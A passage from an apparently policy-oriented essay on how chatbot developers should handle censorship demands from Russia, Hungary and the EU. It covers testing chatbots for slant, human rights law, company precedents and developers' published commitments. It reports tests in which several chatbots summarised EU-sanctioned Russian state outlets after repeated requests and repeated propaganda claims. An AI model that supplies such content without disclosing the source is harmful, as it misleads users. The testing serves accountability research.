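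The source of a slant is harder to trace in Alice, because companies in two countries trained the model. IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* reports that Yandex has said it began training the Alice AI model from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B-base. A slant in Alice's answers about China or family life might come from Alibaba's training data, Yandex's fine-tuning or both. Testing the original Qwen model alongside Alice would help separate the two influences.

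Some models avoid politics whichever country is concerned. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that both Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 refused political requests with very little harmful intent. It found no effect of country on the pattern of refusals, while the later experiment with matched cities did. The two studies used different prompts and models, and matched requests are better suited to detecting such an effect because only the location changes.

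Evidence of what a company's managers were thinking has to come from internal documents, official orders or admissions like Kraynov's, not from comparing chatbots' answers. A research project in Bavaria, bidt's *Authoritarian AI*, is studying how Russian developers build models under state oversight and censorship, and could supply some of this evidence.

### What a test on LGBT topics would need

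The matched requests about China are a good model for testing Russian chatbots. A tester could ask for advice on a first anniversary, a wedding speech or a quarrel with a partner's parents, and change only whether the couple is a man and a woman or two men. The tester could also compare requests about gender transition with requests about other medical treatment.

Suppose a Russian chatbot refuses 50% of questions about two men and 10% of matching questions about a man and a woman, while a foreign chatbot refuses 12% and 8%. The Russian chatbot's gap is 40 points and the foreign chatbot's is 4. The 36-point difference would be hard to explain by a general reluctance to discuss relationships, though it could reflect Russian training text or the preferences of Russian customers.

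The law distinguishes neutral information from claims of equality, and adults from children, which could help show whether it causes a chatbot's refusals. The test should include a bare factual question, a request for a sympathetic description and a question about equality, each asked once by a user who gives their age as 15 and once by a user who gives it as 30. Refusals that followed the law's distinctions would be strong evidence that the law caused them. The law could still be the cause if the chatbot refused every question, because a vague law encourages over-blocking.

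Testers would need to ask every question many times, in Russian and other languages, from Russian and foreign internet addresses. They would need to record the exact chatbot version and service used, and score refusals, omissions, official framing and factual errors separately. Human raters should compare each answer with a reference answer prepared beforehand, without knowing which chatbot wrote it, so that omissions count even if every chatbot makes them. Testers inside Russia would also need to consider their safety, given the law on searching for extremist material.

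Testers could have compared chatbots' answers before and after Hungary repealed its ban in October 2026, but only if somebody had saved answers from before the repeal. A similar comparison is still possible in Russia, where the values check is not yet in use. A tester could collect answers from Alice and GigaChat this winter, then repeat the same questions once the check is in use.

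## Where duties to users and duties to the law conflict

Testers may be able to show that a law changed a chatbot's answers, but that does not settle whether the developer should have obeyed the law. International human rights standards help answer that question. They limit what a state may restrict, but they are less precise about what a company should do when a state ignores those limits.

### When a state may restrict expression

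The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds both Russia and Hungary. Article 19 protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". Because it covers seeking and receiving, a chatbot's user has a right under it whether or not the developer or the model counts as a speaker.

Article 19(3) allows a state to restrict expression under certain conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the treaty, explains them in *General comment No. 34* (2011). The restriction must be set by law, must be necessary and proportionate, and must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. The state has to demonstrate that its restriction meets these conditions, and the committee refuses to grant it a "margin of appreciation", the kind of latitude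 that the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed Hungary in principle.

The committee applied these conditions to a regional forerunner of Russia's law in *Irina Fedotova v. Russian Federation* (2012). In March 2009 Fedotova, a lesbian activist, displayed posters reading "Homosexuality is normal" and "I am proud of my homosexuality" near a secondary school in Ryazan. A court fined her 1,500 roubles, then about $45. The committee found that Russia had violated her right to freedom of expression, read together with the Covenant's ban on discrimination, and told it to prevent similar violations. In 2013, Russia extended the regional ban nationwide.

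### A propaganda law under the Article 19(3) test

To count as "set by law", a restriction must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and it must not give officials unlimited discretion. A ban on "distorted" ideas about social equivalence fails both tests. The Ryazan law was shorter and plainer, but the committee still found it unclear whether "homosexuality" meant an identity, a sexual act or both. Hungary's old section 6/A arguably did better because it banned every portrayal, which left less to guess, but that breadth is a problem under the later conditions.

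Russia told the committee that it was protecting the morals, health and rights of minors, all permitted aims. But the committee doesn't accept restrictions based on morals drawn from only one tradition, and Russia's law now openly serves "traditional values". Protecting minors also became harder to defend as the aim in 2022, when the ban began to cover adults. Protecting the lifestyle of Russians is not a permitted aim unless it counts as protecting public morals.

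To show that a restriction is necessary, a state must establish a "direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". Restrictions that protect children can meet this condition. The committee once accepted Canada's decision to move a teacher to a non-teaching job because he had published material hostile to a religious community whose children attended the district's schools. Russia's Constitutional Court, by contrast, let parliament presume harm. In Fedotova's case, the committee held that Russia had not shown the fine to be necessary, even if she had meant to draw children into a discussion. A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old "Some people in every country are gay" is easier to defend than Fedotova, because the teenager raised the subject.

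A proportionate measure is the least intrusive one that would work. A government worried about children's exposure to sex could restrict explicit material, whoever appears in it, or require settings that parents control. A ban on telling adults that gay couples are equal to straight ones is far more intrusive than either.

The restriction also must not discriminate. The committee noted that the Ryazan law punished propaganda of homosexuality, "as opposed to propaganda of heterosexuality or sexuality generally", and found no evidence to justify the difference. Even if parliament defined every word, limited the ban to children under 12 and reduced the fines, the law would still treat a story about two princes differently from the same story about a prince and a princess.

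A defender of the law could reply that the committee used to take a different view. In *Hertzberg v. Finland* (1982), it accepted on grounds of public morals a Finnish law that punished publicly encouraging "indecent behaviour between persons of the same sex" with a fine or six months in prison. The Covenant's text hasn't changed since, so the defender can say that the committee changed what states had agreed to. The International Commission of Jurists, a lawyers' organisation that wrote an opinion for Fedotova, answered that sexual orientation was not yet a recognised ground of discrimination in 1982. This explains the change but doesn't fully answer whether the committee had the authority to make it. That objection concerns morals and discrimination, however, and the Russian law would still fail on vagueness and necessity.

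### What the standards ask of companies

The Covenant binds states. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies but are not themselves law. Under *Guiding Principle 23*, as reproduced by Global NAPs, a company should obey all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever it operates. If the two conflict, it should "seek ways to honour the principles" of those rights.

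An article from Reuters Events points out that a company sometimes cannot meet its duties to both its users and the law. Principle 23 then requires the company to make an effort, but does not specify how much is enough. According to BIICL, a London institute for international and comparative law, a company should at least not ignore the conflict. It could, for example, interpret the national law narrowly and use complaints to find out how the law affects people.

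Principle 23 is stricter about gross human rights abuses. A company should treat the risk of contributing to one as a matter of legal compliance, even if local law permits the abuse. Giving the police a gay man's conversations might contribute to a gross abuse if he then went to prison for "extremism", but refusing to discuss a novel is not a gross abuse.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a group of companies, investors, campaigners and academics founded in 2008, adapts these standards to technology companies. Its members have included Google, Microsoft and Facebook. In *The GNI Principles*, the group asks members to avoid or minimise the harm from laws that fall short of international standards, and to be able to show what they did. Under its *Implementation Guidelines*, independent assessors review each member company every two years, but the results for individual companies are confidential,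 so users can't look them up.

The guidelines also tell members not to sign voluntary agreements that restrict users' expression in ways the principles do not allow. A developer that signed a contract to adapt a model to a government customer's politics could breach this rule, since no law requires it to sign.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) lets its members decide which countries to work in. In *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts*, it accepts that following its principles may get a service blocked, and that some companies will leave a country while others stay because they believe they can do more good there. It asks companies to consider whether their product would endanger users or empower them. For a chatbot, the answer depends on what duties the developer has to those users.

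### What a developer owes its users

People who ask a chatbot a question generally assume that they are getting its best answer. A developer that silently omits information takes advantage of that assumption, and one that reframes the answer does so even more. Neither propaganda law requires reframing. Russia's Article 6.21 forbids a company from telling a teenager that gay couples are equal to straight ones, but it doesn't require the company to tell him that his feelings will pass. A developer that reframes has done more than the law requires, so it can't use the law as an excuse. Russia's values check could change this if it requires approved answers.

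A developer also owes its users information they need for their health and safety. Someone who asks where to get an HIV test, or where to sleep after his father threw him out for being gay, could come to serious harm without an answer. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child told states in 2003 not to censor, withhold or deliberately misrepresent health information, including sex education. The International Commission of Jurists cited that document in its opinion for Fedotova.

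Read carefully, Article 6.21 allows most such answers, because giving a clinic's address does not promote anything. Article 6.21.2 is harder to satisfy, because advice to a 15-year-old on protecting himself and his boyfriend plainly "demonstrates" a non-traditional relationship. In that case the duty to the user should prevail, since the danger to the boy is real, while the harm the law is meant to prevent is only presumed.

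Equal treatment means that if a chatbot will write a wedding toast for a man and a woman, it will also write one for two men. In theory, a developer could obey the ban and still treat everyone alike by refusing all questions about love and marriage. This would spare gay users the insult of being singled out, but they would still get no answer, and everyone else would lose theirs.

Companies also have a duty to protect users' data, because the authorities can use a propaganda law against the people who ask questions as well as the company that answers them. A log of questions about coming out is close to a list of gay users, which is dangerous in Russia. The GNI's guidelines call for companies to assess the risks of collecting and keeping personal information in each country.

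Filters add to these risks because when one blocks a question, the company has a record of both the question and the forbidden subject it concerned. The company needs to know the subject to give the user an honest notice, but it doesn't need to keep that record afterward. If the company deletes the record, it can't hand it over later.

### The case for complying

Making laws is a state's job, and elections and courts exist to correct bad ones. In Hungary, both helped to end the ban in 2026. A Californian company that ignored the Act in 2021 would have put its own judgement above that of Hungary's elected parliament.

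The same company presumably obeys Hungarian law on fraud and privacy. If it may disregard any law its managers consider unjust, so may a company whose managers consider privacy law unjust. People who like the first company's values have no reason to expect the next company to share them.

When executives in San Francisco decide to defy Russian law, the risk can fall on employees in Moscow, who didn't write the developer's policy and may not be able to leave the country. Russian courts fine company officials personally, and people in publishing face years in prison over novels. The GNI's principles require members to protect the safety and liberty of their staff.

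Finally, users may be better off with a restricted chatbot than with none. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1,000,000 conversations, even a clumsy filter left 945,500 unaffected. If the developer leaves the country or the state blocks the service, users lose all 1,000,000. Some will be about a child's fever or a dismissal from work, and others about the war in Ukraine, on which Yandex's Alice tends to repeat the Kremlin's account. A foreign chatbot that doesn't discuss one subject could still be the best source many Russians have on the others.

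### The case against, and how each side answers

Opponents reply that a developer that complies carries out the discrimination itself. Líra could wrap a book without changing its text, but a chatbot company has to decide which questions from gay users to refuse and then build the refusal into its product. *The Global Network Initiative*, a book chapter about the group of the same name, warns that technology companies increasingly risk becoming complicit in censorship, especially where the rule of law is weak.

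Supporters of compliance can rightly place much of the blame on the parliament that passed the law, but a company's share grows as it decides more for itself. A company that guesses what an official might dislike and trains a model to avoid it bears more of the blame than one that deletes a single item named in a written order.

Averaging across users also obscures who bears the loss, because some users raise the banned topic more than others. A straight engineer in Perm may never run into the restriction, while a gay teenager may run into it on the question he most needs to ask. The engineer does benefit, but that does not make up for the teenager's loss.

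Once people learn that a developer changed its chatbot's answers on one subject at a state's request, they have reason to doubt its answers on others, especially those about that state. Notices could solve this if the company always gives them and only withholds material, since users who can see where the gaps are can rely on the rest, but they don't work if the company reframes its answers.

Opponents also fear that more demands will follow the first. Russia's ban has spread from minors to adults and from homosexuality to childlessness, and a separate law now covers films that "discredit" traditional values. A developer that had built a filter for the first ban could have reused it for all the others. A company that accepts one demand can still refuse another, so slippery slope arguments are often weak. But the company has more to lose by refusing as it gains customers and staff in the country,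 and once it has restricted one subject, it can't claim that it is unable to restrict a second.

The argument from democracy is much weaker for Russia than for Hungary, because Russian voters have no realistic way to remove their government. Even in Hungary, repeal took so long that someone who was 15 when parliament passed the ban was 20 when parliament repealed it. Human rights treaties exist partly to protect small minorities, which can't rely on winning elections.

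A company can stay out of a country instead of obeying or breaking its law. OpenAI, for example, does not list Russia among the places it supports. A developer that stays away does not override the legislature, and it has no local employees for the police to arrest, but users there lose the service.

The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether a restricted chatbot is better than none for the people the restriction is aimed at. If a chatbot openly refuses to discuss homosexuality, a gay teenager is no worse off on that subject than he would be without it, and he can still get help with chemistry. But he would be better off without a chatbot that tells him he is going through a phase. The arguments for complying can justify openly withholding a narrow range of information, but not silently omitting or reframing it. They also fail if staying in the country means storing conversations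 where the police can demand them, because those records could endanger users even if the chatbot's answers were perfect.

### The EU's ban on Russian state media

Many people who oppose propaganda laws support the EU's ban on Russian state media. In March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the broadcasting of RT and Sputnik. Science Feedback's *European Union* lists 18 outlets or groups of outlets under the ban by June 2024, including the news agency RIA Novosti and the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. In May 2024, the European Commission clarified that content-sharing platforms may not host these outlets' material or make it available to people in the EU.

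Chatbots often supply material from Russian state outlets despite EU sanctions. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders tested several chatbots in June and August 2026, as reported in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). When asked, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarised articles from sanctioned outlets, with links and word-for-word excerpts, and did not always mention the sanctions. Google's Gemini and the French chatbot Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused. The group wants the EU to investigate OpenAI and take action against the other companies.

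In these tests the user asked for the banned outlets. In others the user did not:

- Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, put 300 questions about the war to four chatbots in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.
- Researchers at the British think tank Demos tested five models with claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. All five cited it favourably, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. Some 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way, 16.6% treated them as legitimate or endorsed them, and 30.9% never mentioned that the source was under sanctions.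 OpenAI replied that the model tested was an older one, available only to developers and since retired.
- The Global Disinformation Index, in GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated false or contested claims from pro-Kremlin sites in about 70% of their answers on contested topics. It had chosen subjects that mainstream media barely cover.

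The EU has sanctioned the Foundation to Battle Injustice, but the foundation was not on the June 2024 list of banned media. A chatbot that cites the foundation may therefore mislead users without breaching the broadcasting ban. It is also unclear how the ban applies to chatbots, and Maristany de las Casas asked the Commission to clarify this.

Reporters Without Borders argues that Meta AI's refusals prove that the other companies could comply too. Roskomnadzor could make the same argument about homosexuality. Anyone who accepts the argument for EU law but rejects it for Russian law needs to point to a difference between the laws.

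| | Russia's propaganda law | Hungary's ban, 2021–2026 | EU ban on state media |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Approval of a subject, whoever expresses it | Any portrayal to minors | Content from named outlets |
| Clarity | Key words undefined | Broad, with undefined verbs | Clear list of outlets, unclear duties for chatbots |
| Whom it singles out | Gay and transgender people | Gay and transgender people | Organisations linked to the Russian state |
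| Court review | Constitutional Court upheld the original ban | Court of Justice found it unlawful | EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT France in 2022 |

Courts have reviewed all three laws, so the fact that a court has ruled proves little. It matters more whether the court is independent and makes the government justify the law. Because all three laws are published, openness helps distinguish only good compliance from bad. A developer that promises notices to users in Russia should also tell a user in Paris why it has left out an article from RT.

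The other two features distinguish the cases more clearly. The EU ban depends on who publishes something, not what they believe, so a European may argue in public that NATO provoked the war, and a chatbot may explain that argument using other sources. In Russia nobody may publicly argue that a gay couple's relationship is worth as much as a straight couple's. The EU ban also does not imply that there is something wrong with any group of people.

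Even so, the ban fits the Covenant's standards poorly in one respect. The UN Human Rights Committee says restrictions on websites should generally target specific content, and a state may ban a whole publication only if it cannot separate the unlawful content from the rest. The EU banned everything the outlets produce. Rossiyskaya Gazeta prints the official text of Russian laws, so a chatbot that excluded it could not cite the official publication of the propaganda law. Article 20 of the Covenant requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, but the committee says such prohibitions must be necessary and proportionate.

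A less intrusive rule would let chatbots cite these outlets but require them to identify the source. GDI considers a citation of a sanctioned site acceptable if the answer names the source, gives context and debunks false claims where appropriate. A journalist who asks what RT reported yesterday has a good reason to ask and knows where the answer comes from. Someone who asks about Ukraine's electricity supply is deceived if the answer repeats the claims of a supposed human rights group. The developer should correct such answers whether or not sanctions apply, because it owes its users honesty.

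Russia also has lists of named organisations, including the "foreign agents" that GigaChat stopped recommending. Like the EU's list, they do not mention sexual orientation, but the reasons for listing differ. Many of the outlets on Russia's lists are there because they criticised the government, and the committee holds that punishing an outlet solely for that can never be necessary. The EU must meet the same standard by showing that it banned RT for its part in a state's war effort, not for opinions that European governments dislike. A developer that follows the EU's list and rejects Russia's has to be able to defend that distinction for each outlet it leaves out.

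## What a developer can do when a state asks it to comply

Search companies, app makers and Wikipedia faced demands like these long before chatbot developers did. They have tried most of the options a chatbot developer has, from obeying to leaving the country, and their experience shows the likely consequences of each. A developer can also combine options, for example by publishing a demand and contesting it while openly obeying it.

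### Ask for a written order

In spring 2024 the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor told Duolingo, an American language-learning app, to check its own materials and remove whatever broke the law (Meduza's *Duolingo reportedly deletes references to LGBTQ people in app's Russian version*, 2024). Conservative activists had found practice sentences such as "Ben and Peter love each other", according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Duolingo Removes LGBTQ+ References in Censorship Compliance* (2024).

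An order like this leaves the developer to work out what is illegal. The developer should ask which items break the law, under which article, and which official is making the demand. The Global Network Initiative tells members in its guidelines to request this in writing. Roskomnadzor itself declined to act on the YaPlakal ruling because the court hadn't identified the prohibited content, so it is badly placed to object to such a request.

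Duolingo faced a fine of up to 4 million roubles (about $45,000) or a ban, and by early June it had confirmed that it had removed the references to LGBT people. Mezha.Media's *Duolingo removes references to LGBT people in app at Kremlin's request* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company supported LGBTQ+ rights, but that local law prohibited some content and it wanted to keep the app available wherever it legally could. This defence is reasonable for a language course, whose pupils can learn the verb "to love" from other sentences, but weaker for a chatbot, whose users have asked a question and need the answer.

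Companies sometimes make changes without a government order. Russian streaming services took down films that Roskomnadzor had only "recommended" removing, and GigaChat's list of trustworthy media changed a day after bad publicity. A telephone call or a recommendation gives a company no order to challenge in court or show its users, so a developer should not change its model in response to one.

### Contest it

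The Wikimedia Foundation has contested Russian demands and lost. In April 2023 a Moscow court fined it 2 million roubles for keeping an article titled "Russian occupation of the Zaporizhzhia region". A Wikipedia representative had asked the court to reject the removal demand as vague, according to the state news agency TASS, cited by Fortune (2023). In June 2025 the court fined the foundation 3 million roubles for "propaganda of pedophilia" without specifying the articles or the illegal content. That was at least the foundation's seventh case there in seven years, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Fines Wikipedia Operator Nearly $40K Over 'Pedophilia Propaganda'*.

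Legal challenges had a better chance in Hungary. Líra escaped a fine of 12 million forints because of a missing comma, and the European Commission's case eventually ended the ban. A developer should therefore contest a demand wherever judges sometimes rule against the government. In Russia a challenge mostly delays enforcement and creates a public record, which may still justify a lawyer's fee if the lawyer can take the case safely.

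### Narrow it and keep it in one country

Schrage (2006), in *Testimony of Google Inc*, described to the US Congress the company's general rule for illegal search results. When Google received a court order or legal notice from a country, it removed the material only from that country's version of the search engine, such as Google.fr in France, so people elsewhere could still find it.

Google had just launched a censored search engine for China, Google.cn, and estimated that fewer than 2% of Chinese searches would lead to results with pages missing. It also kept its uncensored Chinese-language site open and decided not to host Gmail or its blogging service in China, where the authorities could have demanded users' data. A chatbot company could similarly store users' conversations outside the country that wants the restriction.

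For a chatbot, the narrowest reading of Russia's Article 6.21 would cover statements that approve of same-sex relationships or treat them as equal to others. It would not cover history, foreign marriage law, the addresses of clinics or most novels. The restriction should depend on the user's location rather than language, because a rule that applied to every answer in Russian would impose Russia's law on Russian speakers in Riga and Tel Aviv.

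Removing more than the law requires doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid a fine. The streaming service Ivi has cut scenes unrelated to homosexuality, but in February 2026 the Tagansky court fined it 3 million roubles and Kinopoisk 3.5 million under the part of Article 6.21 that covers propaganda online or in the media, as Antipov notes.

### Tell users in each answer

When Google.cn omitted pages, it displayed a notice that local law had kept some results from appearing (Internet Governance Project). Schrage argued that such notices let users "hold their legal systems accountable". The notices also pressured competitors. Yahoo's Chinese search engine added its own in July 2006, perhaps in response to criticism, according to Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom*.

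China tolerated these notices but blocked a more useful one. On 31 May 2012 Google, which by then served the mainland from Hong Kong, began telling users which of their search words China was blocking. The authorities disabled the feature the same day by blocking the file that contained it. Google tried several workarounds and gave up in December. GreatFire's *Google Bows Down To Chinese Government On Censorship* cites a source in China who said the company had come to see the dispute as "counterproductive".

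The 2006 notice revealed only that something was missing, whereas the 2012 warning showed people which word to avoid. A chatbot's notice can be more specific than the first and less specific than the second by naming the law and the type of information withheld. The chatbot could say, "Russian law doesn't allow me to compare these relationships. I can still answer questions about health, history and the law." If the state forbids even that, the company can no longer comply without deceiving its users and should stop complying.

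### Publish the demand

A notice reaches only users who ask about the restricted subject. If the developer also publishes the state's demand, everyone else can find out about it, including other developers, who learned almost nothing from the Character.AI ruling. Human Rights Watch once asked Google whether it would publish the words it blocked in China and link its notices to an outside archive of removal demands.

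In November 2026 the Russian journalist Ksenia Sobchak announced that she had to close access to three interviews on her YouTube channel because Roskomnadzor had found signs of extremism in them. Her announcement did not keep the interviews available, but viewers knew why they had been removed, and it prompted Antipov's guide to what Russians may still publish. If a company does not announce its agreement with a state first, the state gets to describe it. Duolingo's users, for example, could learn what had happened from TASS, which reported Roskomnadzor's account of the company's letter.

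A developer should publish the order, its legal basis, the date and a plain description of what changed, after removing anything that identifies a user. Where publication is a crime, staff in the country should not be involved.

### Refuse and bear the penalty

Refusing can work, but a state can still punish a company without blocking it completely. In autumn 2002 Google became unavailable in China. It refused to censor its results, and access mostly returned within about two weeks. But the service stayed slow, and people in China couldn't reach it about a tenth of the time. Between 2003 and 2005 its Chinese rival Baidu went from 2.5% of the search market to 46%, while Google fell below 30%. Schrage blamed much of the loss on the poor connection.

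Wikimedia has for years refused to comply with Russia's demands, and its fines have grown. It was fined 2 million roubles (about $32,600) in November 2022 over articles on the war in Ukraine, and said it would appeal (Reuters' *Russia fines Wikimedia Foundation over Ukraine war entries* (2022)). In November 2026 alone its fines came to 26 million roubles. The foundation's Russian division announced in December 2023 that it would close, though its director said Russian-language Wikipedia would continue. Officials have promoted a domestic replacement, but few people use it, which is probably one reason officials have hesitated to block Wikipedia.

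Moskva News Agency's *Суд оштрафовал Wikimedia на 10,8 млн руб. за неудаление запрещенных материалов* (2026) reports that prosecutors warned on 19 November that Wikimedia could become an "undesirable" organisation. That warning is more serious than the fines, which the foundation can afford, because the label could put volunteer editors in Russia at risk of prosecution. A chatbot developer that refuses to comply should likewise consider who else it might put at risk, such as local staff, contractors, or the users who write characters on a service like Character.AI.

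### Withdraw

In January 2010, Google disclosed a cyberattack from China and evidence that outsiders had been reading the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. On 22 March it stopped censoring Google.cn and sent visitors to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) stated that executives in the United States had made every decision and that nobody should hold employees in China responsible. The company did not plan to leave China entirely and meant to keep its researchers and some sales staff there.

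China began blocking results from Google's Hong Kong site and accused Google of breaking a written promise (JURIST's *Google stops censoring China search results after legal dispute* (2010)). In June, hoping to keep its licence, Google replaced the automatic redirect with a landing page (JURIST's *Google to stop redirecting China users to unfiltered Hong Kong search engine* (2010)). Google kept its own promise not to censor, but many Chinese users still lost access to the results.

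When Google entered China in 2006, it said publicly that it would reconsider if the service failed to expand people's access to information. A developer should write down such conditions before it signs its first customer in a country, because they will be harder to agree on once it has revenue there.

Most leading American developers never officially offered their AI services in Russia, so they don't have to withdraw them. OpenAI does not list Russia as a supported country, and Anthropic's and Google's lists for Claude and Gemini have also left it out. The lists don't give reasons, but sanctions, payment problems and security worries are likelier than the propaganda law, since OpenAI serves the United Arab Emirates and adapts ChatGPT to the law there. Character.AI presumably did reach Russian users, since the Tagansky court fined it. People in Russia also reach unsupported services through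 VPNs and intermediaries. They get unrestricted answers but no support from the company, and they may be taking a legal risk.

### What developers have published

OpenAI has made the most specific commitments on localisation. Its February 2026 statement says that adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. ChatGPT must also notify users about omitted material and identify anything added to each answer.

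OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook behind that statement, is looser. Its October edition also says that localisation should not override the binding rules, but it makes an exception for "legal compliance". A government lawyer could argue that the exception covers an order to present gay relationships as inferior. OpenAI's February statement leaves out the exception without explaining whether it still applies. The company should say that the exception permits only omissions with notice.

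OpenAI's two main promises can also conflict. Suppose a law bans every favourable statement about same-sex parents and permits unfavourable ones. If ChatGPT leaves out only what is banned and marks each gap, the remaining answer is still one-sided. To keep both promises, it would have to decline the whole comparison and say why. OpenAI also commits, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), never to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. That commitment covers the quickest way to reframe answers, but not fine-tuning.

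Anthropic addresses the problem through Claude's own conduct. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) says Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. A Russian teenager would learn that Claude was refusing, but not necessarily that a law was the reason, and OpenAI's promise is better on this point.

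The constitution is stricter about deception. It prohibits Claude from creating false impressions, even through selective emphasis or technically true statements, which rules out silent omission as well as reframing. An operator may restrict the subjects Claude discusses but may not make it work against users' basic interests, and Claude should give basic safety information whenever a life is at risk. The constitution also bars Claude from helping with "illegal discrimination" against users, but this offers little protection where the law itself requires the discrimination.

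Claude's constitution describes how Claude should behave, not what Anthropic should do about a government order. It encourages Claude to refuse if Anthropic asks for something unethical, so the company would have to train against its own published text to make the model disparage gay people. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines and doesn't publish all of them. These are supposed to be consistent with the constitution, but outsiders can't check the unpublished ones.

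Google's 2006 rules called for telling users when results had been removed and for removing them only in the country concerned, but the company wrote those rules for search results. In May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which would reveal a restriction written into the prompt but not one imposed by a filter or through training.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires the company's own chatbot to withhold something | A notice in each answer, with the type of information and the reason | Claude says that it can't help, but need not say why |
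| A state wants different facts or a different balance | Barred by the 2026 statement, but the 2025 rulebook has a legal exception | Barred as deception |
| Another company runs the service | OpenAI encourages it to follow the consumer commitments but doesn't require it | The operator may restrict subjects but not harmfully deceive users |
| A government buys a model for its own staff | Ban on aiding persecution applies; promise of notices made only for consumer products | Some specialised models do not fully fit the constitution |
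| People download the model and run it themselves | No specific promise | No specific promise |
| A state threatens a fine or a block | No promise to contest, publish or leave | No promise to contest, publish or leave |

OpenAI says it doesn't bind other companies to these commitments because they may not make sense in every case. It adds that users can always turn to its own products for a "transparent experience", but people in Russia can't, because OpenAI doesn't support ChatGPT there. Someone in Russia who uses a local app built on an OpenAI model may get neither a notice nor an official alternative.

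It is also unclear whether OpenAI's promises for products it provides "directly to consumers" apply when a ministry hands out the chatbot. OpenAI (2025) offered partner countries a customised ChatGPT for their citizens, in coordination with the US government, and it has been piloting a version for students in Estonia. The promises seem not to cover the Emirati project, which OpenAI described as being for the government's own use. OpenAI could remove the uncertainty by making notices and balanced facts a condition of every government contract for a product the public will use.

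No one can guarantee that a downloadable model will show notices, because whoever runs the model can remove them. The developer can still refuse to train the model to repeat a state's position, and can publish what it trained the model to withhold.

### A procedure for deciding

Neither obeying every law nor obeying none is a defensible policy for a company, even though either would save it trouble. Wong (2008), testifying to the US Senate for Google, distinguished three kinds of restriction: limits that nearly everyone shares, such as bans on child pornography; limits rooted in a country's history, such as Germany's laws against Nazi propaganda; and political censorship. Russia and Hungary would both put their laws in the second group, so it is more useful to ask how complying with a demand would change the AI's answers and affect the people who receive them.

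The developer works through these questions in order. A step marked "law" is supported by a legal rule. A step marked "policy" is similar to a commitment that at least one developer has published. A step marked "argument" depends on ethical reasoning that a reader may reject.

| Question | If the answer is no | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does a written demand name the material and a valid legal basis that covers it? | Change nothing and ask for one | Law |
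| Would everything the model still says be true and balanced? | Refuse | Policy and argument |
| Would users keep health and safety information, and would their records stay out of the state's reach? | Refuse that part; if the state won't separate it, refuse everything | Argument, with some policy |
| Has the developer tried the courts and regulators that might help? | Contest the demand first | Law |
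| Can it limit the restriction to what the law forbids and to the users the law covers? | Refuse | Policy and argument |
| Can it tell users in each answer and publish the demand? | Refuse | Policy and argument |
| Are the people the restriction targets better off with this chatbot than without it? | Refuse, or leave if refusing endangers staff | Argument |

A developer that reaches the end of these questions may comply, openly and for a limited time. It should put the restriction in a system prompt or filter, which it can change in minutes, and set a date to go through them again.

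### Case 1: Russia demands that the chatbot refuse the topic to all ages

If Roskomnadzor orders a developer to make its chatbot refuse every question about homosexuality, whoever asks, the demand goes further than the law as written. Article 6.21 forbids propaganda, and its text doesn't count a neutral answer to an adult as propaganda. The developer can point this out and ask for a narrower demand, but it will probably get either no answer or a fine.

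The developer should also reject the demand on health and safety grounds. Refusing all questions on the subject would deny help to a man asking where to get an HIV test and a boy whose father has thrown him out, which is incompatible with any published promise to users.

A company with no staff in Russia can refuse to comply and wait, as Wikimedia has. Fines are hard to collect from abroad, and its users get full answers until Russia blocks the service. A company with staff there could offer to decline only the question of whether same-sex relationships are equal to others, and tell users it is declining, while it moves those staff out of danger. If Roskomnadzor demands that it not discuss the subject at all, the company should leave Russia.

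Some reasonable people would accept the total refusal, as long as it was open, because they think a restricted chatbot is better than none. Others would reject even the narrow offer because it still singles out one group's relationships as a subject to avoid. The narrow offer is defensible as a way to protect staff, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement.

### Case 2: Russia demands that the chatbot call same-sex relationships inferior

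The developer should refuse at the second question. Existing law doesn't support the demand either, because Article 6.21 does not require reframing. If future rules extended the values check to foreign models, the demand might gain a legal basis, but the developer should still refuse. OpenAI's statement rules out changing the balance of facts for a country, and Anthropic's constitution rules out deceiving users. Complying would also be unethical, because the company would be telling gay users something degrading that it has no good reason to believe.

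The chatbot can still report that Russian law calls the idea of social equivalence "distorted" and explain the reasons officials give. Attributing a view to the government is different from asserting it, and a student writing about the law needs to know the government's view.

A state might instead let the chatbot answer freely if every answer on the subject began with the official position, labelled as such. This demand would be harder to judge. OpenAI's rule on identifying added material might allow it, and some people would accept it as they accept a government health warning on a packet. But a gay teenager who asked for advice would have to read the state's disapproval every time, so the developer should give the official position only to users who ask about it.

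### Case 3: Hungary demands an age gate before April 2026

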